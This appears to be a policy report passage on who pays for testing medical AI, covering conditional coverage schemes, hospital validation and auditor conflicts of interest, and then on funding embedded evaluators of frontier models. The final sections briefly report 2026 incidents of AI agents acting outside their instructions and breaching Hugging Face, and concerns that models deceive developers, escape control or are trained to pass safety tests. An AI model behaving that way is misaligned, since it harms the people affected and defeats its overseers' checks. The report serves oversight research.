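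Few AI products would qualify. The device must be separately payable, which excludes software that hospitals pay for from a bundled payment. It must not yet have started its main study. Lower-risk devices must generally be seeking De Novo authorisation, or a 510(k) based on a product that went through De Novo within the previous 18 months, which rules out most imaging software.

The comment period on the detailed proposal closed on 13 October 2026. RAPID takes effect only when CMS publishes a final notice, and there was no report of one by early December.

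### Germany's health apps

Germany's scheme has the longest record with software of any abroad. Doctors there have been able to prescribe health apps since 2020, and the public insurers, which cover about nine in ten Germans, have to pay for any app on an official list. Most of the apps guide patients through treatment for conditions such as depression, insomnia or back pain. Only products that patients use can be listed, so the eye algorithm, which a clinic uses, would not qualify.

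The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices decides on each application within three months. An app with good comparative evidence gets a permanent listing. One without it can get a provisional listing for 12 months if the developer submits preliminary data and a study plan drawn up with an independent institution. The institute can extend the provisional listing by up to 12 months. An app that has not shown a benefit by then comes off the list, and insurers stop paying.

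By the end of 2024 the institute had listed just under 70 apps, roughly four in five of them provisionally at first. Most of those went on to a permanent listing, and around ten apps came off the list, some because their studies had failed and others because the company gave up or ran out of money. Nearly all the permanently listed apps are supported by a randomised trial, whereas few of the American devices that Abulibdeh and colleagues examined have a registered trial of any kind.

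Most of the trials are modest. Patients knew whether they had the app, many control groups were just on a waiting list for it, and the main outcome was often the patient's own answers to a questionnaire. Under those conditions, people tend to report improvement whatever they were given. Developers also had only about a year, which is too short to measure slow outcomes. But most software makers have never had to produce any evidence of benefit against a comparison group.

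Insurers most dislike the price during the trial period. The developer sets it for the first year, within limits, and the insurers' association then negotiates a lower one. First-year prices have averaged more than €500 for a course, and negotiated prices less than half of that. Insurers therefore pay the higher price while the evidence is still being gathered, though the developer can use that income to pay for the trial.

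From 2026, German law requires at least 20 percent of an app's negotiated price to depend on measured results. These include how much patients use the app, how satisfied they are and how they rate their own health. Only the last is an outcome, and without a comparison group it has the same weakness as the blood pressure targets in ACCESS.

### South Korea and England

South Korea has applied conditional payment to medical AI more directly than any other country. *Coverage with Evidence Development Programs for Medical Technologies in Asia-Pacific Regions* (Myung, Tanaka and colleagues, 2021) describes the country's older scheme for uncertain technologies, under which patients pay a larger share of the cost while evidence accumulates. Several of the paper's authors work for the device maker Medtronic. Since late 2023 a similar arrangement has covered AI products that the government designates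 as innovative, starting with software that classifies strokes from brain scans.

For up to three years, a hospital can either claim a fee from the national insurer, with the patient paying 90 percent of it, or charge the patient directly up to a ceiling. The insured fee is at most a few thousand won, or roughly two dollars. The company is supposed to use this time to collect evidence for a full assessment. The first of these periods are only now ending, so it is too early to say how many products will pass. Charging patients directly is a worry because hospitals may choose it to earn more, and patients can't easily judge whether software will improve the reading of their scan.

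England's NICE began early value assessments in 2022. They let the NHS use a promising technology for a few years while the developer fills evidence gaps that NICE has listed, and NICE can withdraw its support if the developer does not. In 2023 it allowed hospitals to use AI that outlines organs for radiotherapy on these terms, and in early 2025 it did the same for four programs that look for fractures on X-rays. But in 2023 it found too little evidence for AI that looks for lung cancer on chest X-rays and recommended it only for research, though hospitals already using such software could continue if they evaluated it.

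These assessments come with no funding. Hospitals buy the product from their own budgets, and the company has to arrange the studies. A few months before NICE's decision on chest X-rays, the NHS in England announced a £21 million fund to help hospitals buy AI for chest scans and X-rays, so developers had little reason to worry about what NICE would decide.

### The objections to conditional coverage

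Manufacturers and some patient groups want to end CED. Gaumer, Bassano and colleagues (2023), in *Medicare Coverage Processes*, a report that AdvaMed commissioned, complain that national reviews have become slower and less predictable. Zeitler and colleagues, who want to keep the policy, similarly argue that a company may hesitate to fund a study when it does not know how long the study will have to continue, what result would count as success, or whether a poor result would end coverage.

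The defibrillator registry burdened hospitals, but some studies avoid this. CMS let the makers of leadless pacemakers, which sit entirely inside the heart, study them using Medicare claims. Medtronic's study compared patients who had its device with patients who had ordinary pacemakers, and hospitals did not have to enter any data. After two years, patients with the leadless device had needed about a third fewer further procedures. The study was not randomised, and it worked because both groups appeared in the claims. Software that does not appear on bills could not be studied this way.

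The objection about access rests on a comparison by the USC Schaeffer Center. At hospitals in CED registries, 16.3 percent of discharged patients were from rural areas, compared with 25.4 percent at other hospitals. The gap was smaller for low-income patients, who made up 27.5 percent of discharges at registry hospitals and 31.0 percent at the others. The Center concludes that CED shuts out rural patients and skews the evidence towards people who live near large hospitals.

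The second half of that is persuasive. The first is harder to establish, because the registries mainly cover heart procedures that need specialist teams, and those teams would be in big urban hospitals under any payment rule. The Center replies that CED has also applied to simple treatments, such as breathing machines for sleep apnoea. But Zeitler and colleagues found no approved studies for those machines, so that example cannot explain which hospitals took part. A better test would compare how widely heart devices spread under CED with how widely equally demanding devices spread when Medicare covered them outright.

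Whether CED widened access depends largely on what CMS would have done without it. CMS says it might not have covered these products at all, while critics assume it would have covered them in full. Either was possible for catheter-placed valves in 2012. Medicare had already stopped paying for the lung operation, so patients could get it covered only through the trial. Tunis, Hatfield and colleagues (2025), in *Medicare Coverage Of Medical Technologies In A New Era*, argue for making the studies cheaper and more flexible rather than abolishing the policy. Sean Tunis was a senior CMS official when the agency was developing it.

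### A deadline, a funded study and a credible threat

The eye company's figures show how much the length of the conditional period matters. Under the earlier rule, payment lasts two years and then continues only after a positive trial. The table applies the same rule to periods of other lengths.

| Years of payment before proof is due | A scheme of similar length | Chance of success at which testing starts to pay |
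|---|---|---|
| 1 | Germany's provisional listing | 31% |
| 2 | The same, with the full extension | 42% |
| 3 | South Korea's temporary payment | 63% |
| 4 | The repealed American rule of 2021 | No chance is high enough |

With a one-year limit, the company needs a 31 percent chance of success to justify the trial, the same as if payers required proof first, because four years of sales depend on the trial either way. It also earns $8 million while the trial runs. But companies with hopeless products will also apply, collect a year's income and leave, which is a good reason for Germany to ask for preliminary data. These figures assume five years of sales. Software that a better product replaces after three years would need an even shorter limit, because two years of unconditional payment would leave only $8 million of income dependent on the trial.

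Short time limits only suit outcomes that appear quickly. A year is long enough to see whether insomnia improves or whether a patient flagged by the eye algorithm reaches a specialist, but not whether fewer people go blind. A payer that cares about the slower outcome could accept evidence on the quicker one for now and set a later deadline for evidence on the slower one.

Someone must also pay for the study. A federal institute funded the lung trial, and the makers of heart devices had sales large enough to fund theirs. With oxygen for headaches, even the threat of no coverage at all produced no evidence, because no company stood to lose sales.

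Then the payer has to be willing to stop paying. CMS did not refuse to pay nationally in any of the seven CED decisions it ended. It either covered the product or left the choice to its contractors. Refusing is hard once patients depend on a treatment. In 2012, after years of conditional funding, the body that advises the Dutch government on coverage drafted a recommendation to stop paying for drugs for two rare inherited diseases. Patients protested, and the government went on paying. The Dutch now limit conditional coverage to a few kinds of medicine, such as those for rare diseases. *Coverage with evidence development for medicines with insufficient evidence of clinical benefit* (Versteeg, Stam and colleagues, 2025) reviews this scheme.

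It should be easier to stop paying for an algorithm than for a drug that keeps someone alive, but Medicare paid separately for CAD for 15 years. Much of the difference between Germany and the United States is in what happens if officials do nothing. A provisional German listing expires unless the developer earns its renewal. A CED decision stays in force until CMS finds the staff to review it, publishes a proposal and defends it in public.

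## Who pays for the test, and whether that changes the result

Even a payer that enforces its deadlines relies on whoever runs the study. Developers pay for most studies of their own products, hospitals sometimes check a product on their own patients, and outside laboratories have offered to test AI for a fee. Who pays can affect how hard a tester looks for problems and what it reports.

### What it costs a hospital to check a product

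Local validation, testing a product on the buyer's own patients and equipment, can catch problems that a developer's study misses. Hospitals that used Epic's sepsis program, for example, could have compared its alerts with their own records to see how many patients it missed. But Medicare has no billing code for local validation, so the hospital usually pays for it from its own budget. Jain, Cheatham and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* that technology budgets are small and mostly committed to records systems, equipment and salaries. A program that writes clinical notes brings in no fee of its own, so the licence and any testing are both new costs.

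Nobody seems to have published a full account of those costs. *Current challenges for global equity related to the implementation of artificial intelligence*, a review of AI for children's scans, cites one health system that put the cost of running four AI tools at $1.7 million over five years, or $425,000 each. That figure includes labour and annual service fees, so validation was only part of it. The health system made a net gain because of additional procedures, as Parikh and Helmchen had said might happen. *Paying for clinical AI* recommends that hospitals count validation, monitoring and oversight in the price of a product, along with any patient data they give the vendor.

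A small clinic that bought the eye algorithm would have little reason to check its accuracy. Suppose the clinic sends 200 diabetic patients to a specialist after the software examines them, and pays $175 for each visit because no insurer covers it. The check costs $35,000. If the clinic pays the company $55 per examination and collects $64, the top of Medicare's range, it needs almost 3,900 examinations to earn that back. Only about 20 of the 200 patients would have the disease. If the software caught 18 of them, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 68 to 99 percent, so the clinic still would not know whether the product was good. A large hospital can test more patients and get a more precise answer.

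### How many hospitals test

Paige Nong, a health policy researcher at the University of Minnesota, and her colleagues published some of the first national figures on hospitals' use and testing of predictive models in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) summarises the figures, which come from 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. About 65 percent of the hospitals used predictive models, which estimate things like which inpatients will get worse or who will miss an appointment. Of those, 61 percent had tested their models for accuracy on their own patients, and 44 percent had tested them for bias, meaning worse performance for some groups of patients.

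Newer figures are higher. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) compares two years of the same survey and separates hospitals that test nearly all their models from those that test a few.

| Hospitals that use predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested at least a few for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
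| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Tested at least a few for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Monitored all or most models after installing them | Not asked | 58% |
| Monitored at least a few | Not asked | 79% |

Nong's figures seem to count only hospitals that tested all or most of their models. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the 2024 survey and a slightly different method. It found that 47 percent of hospitals did all three checks on most of their models, while 33 percent did not do even one of them on most of their models.

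These figures probably overstate how rigorously hospitals test AI. Only about half of hospitals answered the survey. It went to whoever knew most about each hospital's information technology, yet 15 percent of the 2024 respondents did not know whether their hospital tested for accuracy, and 21 percent did not know whether it tested for bias. A hospital that spent an afternoon comparing alerts with charts also counts the same as one that ran a careful study. In late 2024 Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, said he did not know of any American health system that could do the validation needed, according to Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024).

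Nong's team found that local testing was more common at hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to multi-hospital systems or built their own models. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025), the researchers suggested that other hospitals may skip testing because of its cost, because they lack technical staff or financial incentives, or because they believe nobody requires it. The survey cannot separate these reasons, because hospitals with money also tend to have the staff. A testing grant might do little for a poor rural hospital that has nobody to run the test.

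Hospitals were also less likely to test models used for billing or outpatient follow-up than models that predict which inpatients are at risk. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, the researchers thought this "may reflect a misperception" that administrative software is safer. At the University of California, San Francisco, clinicians examined a scheduling tool that predicted missed appointments partly from patients' ethnicity, financial class and body mass index. The software double-booked the slots of predicted no-shows, who got less time with the clinician if everyone came. The health system decided to offer these patients flexible times, video visits and help with transport instead.

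Hospitals may now be adopting AI faster than they are adopting these checks. In 2024, 61 percent of the hospitals that did just one of the three checks on most of their predictive models already used generative AI, compared with 40 percent of those that did all three. Many hospitals in the second group planned to start within a year. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that 77 percent of all hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. Hospitals with high margins were more likely both to adopt AI and to test it, so patients at poorer hospitals encounter less AI, but the AI they encounter is less likely to have been checked locally.

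### Japan's fee for managing AI software

In 2022, Japan's national fee schedule made the safe management of AI image-reading software a condition of a supplement that large hospitals can claim for reading CT and MRI scans. The supplement was worth ¥3,000 per patient per month, or a little over $20. To qualify, a hospital had to manage the software according to guidelines from the radiologists' professional society and have a minimum number of full-time radiologists.

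This supplement does not increase when a hospital runs the software more often, so it avoids the overuse that Parikh and Helmchen feared from a fee per use. But a hospital that tests its software thoroughly gets the same money as one that does the minimum, and neither has to publish what it finds. The staffing condition also directs the money to big hospitals, which in the United States are the most likely to test anyway. Nobody appears to have measured whether Japanese hospitals test more than they did before 2022.

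When the American government wanted every hospital to adopt electronic records, it set up regional centres to give smaller hospitals technical support. Nong's team suggested using these centres as a model for support with AI. Such a centre could also combine patient data from many small hospitals, which would solve the eye clinic's problem of having only 20 ill patients to test on.

### Payments to the clinicians who advise hospitals

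A doctor who advises a hospital on a device may also receive money from its maker. American companies must report such payments to a public database. *Characterizing industry payments for FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Bergman, Patel and Shah, 2025) used it to find $59.3 million in payments for AI devices to 46,315 clinicians between 2017 and 2023, excluding about $60 million for research. The yearly total rose from $5.3 million to $14.5 million, still only 1 percent of what device makers paid clinicians for all their products.

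Most payments were small, and the median in cardiology was $21. Three-quarters of the heart-rhythm specialists who treat Medicare patients received a payment, compared with only 8 percent of diagnostic radiologists. One company, Biosense Webster, supplied 82.5 percent of the money in the heart-rhythm field.

Bergman and colleagues had no data on which devices the clinicians used, so they could not tell whether the payments influenced anyone. They cite earlier research in which doctors were much more likely to use implants from companies that paid them, although companies may also seek out doctors who already prefer their products. After adjustment for other differences, hospitals with at least 400 beds were 1.76 times as likely as those with fewer than 100 to have a clinician who received AI payments, and teaching hospitals were 1.34 times as likely as others. The payments could weaken local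 validation because these hospitals also have the staff to test software properly, and the people best able to find a product's faults may be accepting money from its maker.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

It is hard to tell whether payment changes what a tester reports, because a company that can choose its tester may choose a lenient one. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) used a randomised experiment on environmental auditors in Gujarat, India, to solve this problem.

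Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories with a high potential for pollution to hire an auditor every year. The auditor measured pollution on three visits and sent a report to the state regulator. Auditors needed certification, which they could lose for a false report, and could not audit the same factory for more than three years running. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The average price was about 24,000 rupees ($480), while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost around 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors could not have taken all the measurements they reported.

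The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half stayed under the old system. For the others, the researchers made several changes at once. They randomly assigned each factory an auditor, whom it had to accept. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

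Near the end, the engineers also repeated readings at some of the factories under the old system, where auditors did not expect it. For particulates, the soot and dust from factory boilers, the auditors had reported only 7 percent of readings above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59 percent above it. The auditors had reported most factories as just under the limit, where a report was unlikely to attract attention.

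| Share of particulate readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit | Auditors' reports | Engineers' repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Factories that chose and paid their auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Factories with an assigned, centrally paid auditor | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29 percent of readings as legal. The reform cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the factories assigned to them under the new one, so the result is not explained by better auditors volunteering for the new system.

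About six months after the last audit, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system than at the others. Most of the improvement was in waste water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system accounted for part of the difference, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. The worst polluters made most of the cuts, so the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. These factories had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for readings far above the limit.

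### Which part of the reform did the work

The experiment cannot directly show the effect of each change on its own, because the researchers had too few factories to test the changes separately and introduced them as a package. They also doubted that some of the changes would work alone. If factories still chose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency would still get more work, whatever the engineers found. If nobody repeated the readings, an auditor could take the higher fee and accept money from the factory as well. Auditors assigned at random but paid the old price could not have afforded to take the measurements.

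The evidence about individual parts of the new system is weaker. Reported pollution at the factories with assigned auditors fell gradually during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when pay for accuracy began. The timing suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, but there was no comparison group of assigned auditors without a bonus. Repeat readings may also improve accuracy on their own. Under the old system, auditors reported more accurately after the engineers had recently checked one of their clients, which suggests that they feared more checks. Extra income alone probably did not make auditors honest, since firms working under both systems had that income and still filed misleading reports for the factories that hired them.

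The researchers raised the money for the central fund, so the experiment doesn't show who would pay for a permanent one. A government could charge factories a levy. Factories would then still pay for the audits but would no longer control the auditor.

### When bond issuers began to pay for ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a company is to repay its bonds, and a better rating lets the company borrow more cheaply. In 1970, Moody's, one of the two biggest agencies, switched from charging investors to charging the companies it rated. Its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) made the same switch in July 1974.

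Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings before S&P did. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this gap to measure the effect of who pays. They compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's until S&P also began charging issuers, then rose until there was no difference. Because the comparison was between ratings of the same bonds, the change can't be explained by companies in general becoming safer.

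In a summary of the study, Jiang and colleagues estimate that S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average. That lowered the interest rate on a bond by about a tenth of a percentage point, saving the issuer roughly $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only on bonds that were likely to bring it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

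S&P's ratings rose only for the bonds where it had most to gain. S&P might have been too strict before 1974, so the higher ratings were not necessarily wrong, but there would be no obvious reason for this pattern if it had only been correcting that strictness. The study was not randomised and covers one agency's switch, so it is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment. It also found a much smaller bias. S&P's ratings moved by a fraction of a category, while Gujarat's auditors hid a large share of illegal pollution.

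### Does reputation keep testers honest?

People who defend client-paid testing argue that a tester's reports are valuable only if others trust them. If a rating agency sold good ratings, investors would soon ignore them and companies would stop paying for them. The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, concludes that despite the conflict of interest, charging issuers produces a stronger and less biased signal than charging investors or having the government sponsor ratings. It notes that even in the 2008 financial crisis, lower-rated mortgage securities defaulted more often than higher-rated ones. That shows the ratings put securities in roughly the right order, but not that they were at the right level, since an agency could inflate all of them and keep the order.

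Repeat business can also make testing less rigorous, because the returning customer is the company being tested. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but did not default less often. Investors seemed to notice, since they paid less for those companies' bonds than the ratings would justify. In Gujarat, factories could reward lenient auditors by rehiring them, and a reputation for accuracy mattered so little that both the factories and the regulator regarded the reports as unreliable.

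Reputation works best when mistakes are discovered and the people harmed can choose another tester. Investors eventually learn which bonds defaulted, but a hospital may not learn for years that its software missed a tumour, and may then blame the radiologist.

The problem remains when the buyer pays. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which participants acting as investor-paid raters leaned towards ratings that suited their clients' positions. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could be expected to scrutinise the rating. A hospital that has already bought a program and promoted it to its staff may likewise prefer a favourable report, which would give a tester that wants more work from the hospital a reason to write one.

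### Health AI assurance laboratories

Around the start of 2024, researchers, technology company staff and two federal officials proposed a nationwide network of "assurance laboratories" to test health AI in the medical journal *JAMA*. The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include large hospital systems and technology companies, took up the idea and drafted rules for certifying laboratories. Jain and colleagues supported a network as a first step, but wanted shared software that hospitals could run themselves to replace it gradually, because testing how a tool fits into a hospital's work has to happen in that hospital.

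If developers chose and paid the laboratories, the arrangement would be close to Gujarat's old system. If hospitals paid, the poorer ones would go without testing, and the others could wait for another hospital to commission the report. Big academic hospitals were the natural places to run the laboratories, but some of them develop AI and would have been testing competitors' products. Republican members of Congress raised concerns about such conflicts of interest in 2024.

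The plan lost its government support soon afterwards. Both officials who helped write the proposal left government in early 2025, and the health department's new leaders were critical of the coalition. AdvaMed also opposed new third-party evaluation. The coalition shifted much of its effort to standard summaries of what a product does and how its developer tested it, and to guidance written with the Joint Commission, which charges hospitals for accreditation. There is no sign that the FDA or Medicare ever required a laboratory's report for authorisation or payment, so there is no record for judging how honest the laboratories would have been.

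Shared testing software has made more progress. Epic has released a tool that lets hospitals test models on their own patients' records, and two academic groups have contributed code. Epic also sells models, so hospitals that use the tool depend on a seller of models for the software to test them. This conflict of interest is milder than when a developer chooses its own auditor, because the hospital uses its own records and can see the result. The tool also makes testing cheaper, though a hospital still needs someone who can interpret the results.

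Under a laboratory scheme that copied Gujarat's reform, the eye company's customers might pay a levy of $1 on each of their 200,000 examinations a year. The resulting $200,000 fund would cover about 1,140 specialist examinations to check the software against. About 114 of those patients would have the disease, enough to estimate sensitivity to within five or six percentage points, which the small clinic could not do with its $35,000. The fund would assign the laboratory by lot. A second laboratory would repeat a fifth of the tests, and the first would earn more if the results agreed.

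The second laboratory would need cases that the developer had never seen, because a developer that knows the test images can adjust its software to do well on them. Gujarat's factories could similarly run their pollution controls on the day they knew their auditor was coming. The scheme would do more for technical and clinical validation than for clinical utility, because two laboratories can easily run the same algorithm on the same photographs, but repeating a trial of whether patients keep their sight would cost as much as the first one.

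Honest reports would also have to affect the developer's income. In Gujarat, a bad report could lead the regulator to shut off a factory's power. If an American laboratory found that an AI product was less accurate than its developer had claimed, Medicare would keep paying the same rate for it unless CMS or one of its contractors chose to reconsider.

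## What the medical record implies for funding AI safety evaluation

Medicare can at least stop paying for a product that turns out to be worse than promised. Companies and individuals buy access to general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, directly from the developer, with no payer in between to ask for proof. The safety questions also differ from those in medicine. Evaluators of the most capable ("frontier") models want to know whether a model could help someone attack computer systems or make a biological weapon, whether users can get around its safeguards, and whether it might deceive its developer.

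### Who could play the payer's part

Business customers, governments, liability insurers and investors could all attach conditions to the money they provide, but they currently ask for other kinds of evidence.

A business customer usually wants to know that the model does its work well and that the vendor will protect the customer's data, so it asks for a security audit and tries the model on its own documents or code. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) quotes Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, who says that many evaluations look only at performance and leave out how often a model writes software with security holes and how much its answers vary with the prompt.

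Government buyers evaluate AI for their own uses. In April 2025 the White House budget office told American agencies to test AI before relying on it for decisions that affect people's rights or safety. This resembles a hospital's local validation. An agency that processes benefit claims learns whether the model handles claims properly, but has no reason to check whether it would help someone outside the agency make a weapon.

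A few specialist insurers want an audit before they cover a company's AI, while several large American insurers asked regulators in 2025 to let them exclude AI from ordinary liability policies. Investors get the least evidence about a company's AI, because securities law requires a listed company to disclose its serious risks but doesn't require it to run tests to find them.

### Why buyers underpay for safety tests

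An insurer that pays for a useless eye examination loses its own money, and may pay again for treatment if the examination misses disease. The buyer of a general-purpose model bears much less of the harm from a poor evaluation. If a criminal uses a chatbot to plan an attack on a water company, the victims are the people who drink the water, many of whom may never have paid for AI.

Suppose a safety test costs $20 million, and fixing the problems it finds would cut the chance of a major accident over the coming year from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The accident would do $10 billion of damage, of which $500 million would fall on the developer, $500 million on its 10,000 business customers and $9 billion on everyone else. The test is worth $50 million to society but only $2.5 million to the developer. Each customer should be willing to pay about $250. Even if they all paid, their money and the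 developer's $2.5 million would cover only $5 million of the cost, and any one customer would do better to let the others pay.

Medical payers had stronger reasons to test, yet American insurers paid for computer-aided detection (CAD) for years without running a trial of it. Finding someone to fill the payer's role for general-purpose AI would therefore not be enough to ensure rigorous testing.

Because developers bear some of the losses from accidents, the example predicts too little testing rather than none. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents acted outside their instructions. Courts could increase developers' share of those losses by making them pay for harm to strangers, but a company can't pay more than it owns, and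 victims might struggle to prove which model was involved.

A payer also needs to know what evidence to ask for. The eye algorithm does one task, and its answers can be checked against a specialist's diagnosis. Ajeya Cotra, who works for an evaluator but was giving a personal view, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. A payer that demanded a passing score today might encourage companies to train their models to pass the tests.

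Timing is another difference between medicine and AI. A medical payer acts when a clinic uses the product, and until then the product can harm few people outside a trial. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, notes in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a developer's own staff may use a model long before its release, and that some of the worst risks could arise then. A condition on sales would have come too late for the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo says that checks on the finished model could not have caught the incident because the trouble began much earlier in development.

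### Who pays for evaluation now

Developers run and fund most of the testing themselves. Their staff have the best access and the clearest conflict of interest. An outside check shows that the conflict can matter. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

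The UK's AI Security Institute is the best-known public evaluator. In 2025 its budget was about £66 million a year, all from taxpayers. It tests models before and after release, but only with developers' consent, because British law gives it no power to require developers to hand over a model.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit funded mainly by donations from foundations and individuals. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by employees of the leading developers. The British institute is among its donors, and it earns a little from a contract to advise the European Union's AI Office. Its rule on donations used to be looser. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that it was open to gifts from individual employees, though not senior decision-makers, as long as they made up less than half its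 funding. METR still accepts free use of the companies' models, which a nonprofit might find hard to replace.

Philanthropy has grown quickly. METR's *Updates* reported about $71 million in commitments over the six months to August 2026. In October, the foundation Coefficient Giving gave $22.7 million to another nonprofit that evaluates models, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. But a few wealthy donors can change their minds, and AI users have no say in what they fund.

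Paid contractors are the newest arrangement at this scale. In September 2026 Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture to test its models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic's share alone would average at least $200 million a year, more than twice the British institute's budget.

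Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture already runs the largest deployment of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Accenture is therefore Anthropic's customer, contractor and examiner, and a harsh report could hurt both companies. Anthropic acknowledged the problem and said that pooled or government money would be better, but neither source exists yet.

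OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers assessors money or free use of its models, and that payment never depends on the findings. This rule doesn't remove the incentive to be hired again, which Gujarat's auditors also had.

### What the 2026 agreements allow

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that outside evaluators would work inside the company with an employee's access. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge. The terms came out over the next two months, in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and in the evaluators' statements.

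| Evaluator | Money | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | No fee; Anthropic provides laptops, offices and internal tools | Six staff, with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk teams | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic pays | Less than METR's | Narrower rights to publish than METR's |
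| Transluce at OpenAI | No fee; OpenAI covers computing costs | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI can ask for redactions; no results on internal-only models |

In every case the developer chose the evaluator. Anthropic's redaction categories include customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

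OpenAI keeps more control. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the company must approve each member of the nonprofit's team and decides on every request for further access. Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused and can take disputes to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings. But Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models that worry Apollo.

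OpenAI also signed up METR, Apollo and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, and can ask any of them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which bar OpenAI from asking for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish anything it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

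Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. To him, Goodfire's role looks like contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. He cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down.

### How much the evidence can be checked

Anthropic has used its right to redact an outside assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact anything non-public from it, a broader right than the one it had announced three weeks earlier, which covered only narrow categories. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could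 help other developers move faster.

A British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not hand over the full report, and accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify. METR had concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though with substantial uncertainty.

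### Access as a form of payment

METR's refusal of money removes one of the levers that Gujarat's factories had over their auditors. The companies still decide whether METR gets in.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR's need for good working relationships with AI companies affected its judgement calls, though METR stands by its conclusions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a joint assessment of whether AI agents inside the companies could start running on their own without permission. METR let each company withdraw silently at any point before the company approved the use of its confidential information. METR also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant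 to its main question.

An evaluator that did not need to be invited back would probably have less reason to omit a borderline claim, though omitting a weak one is sensible editing.

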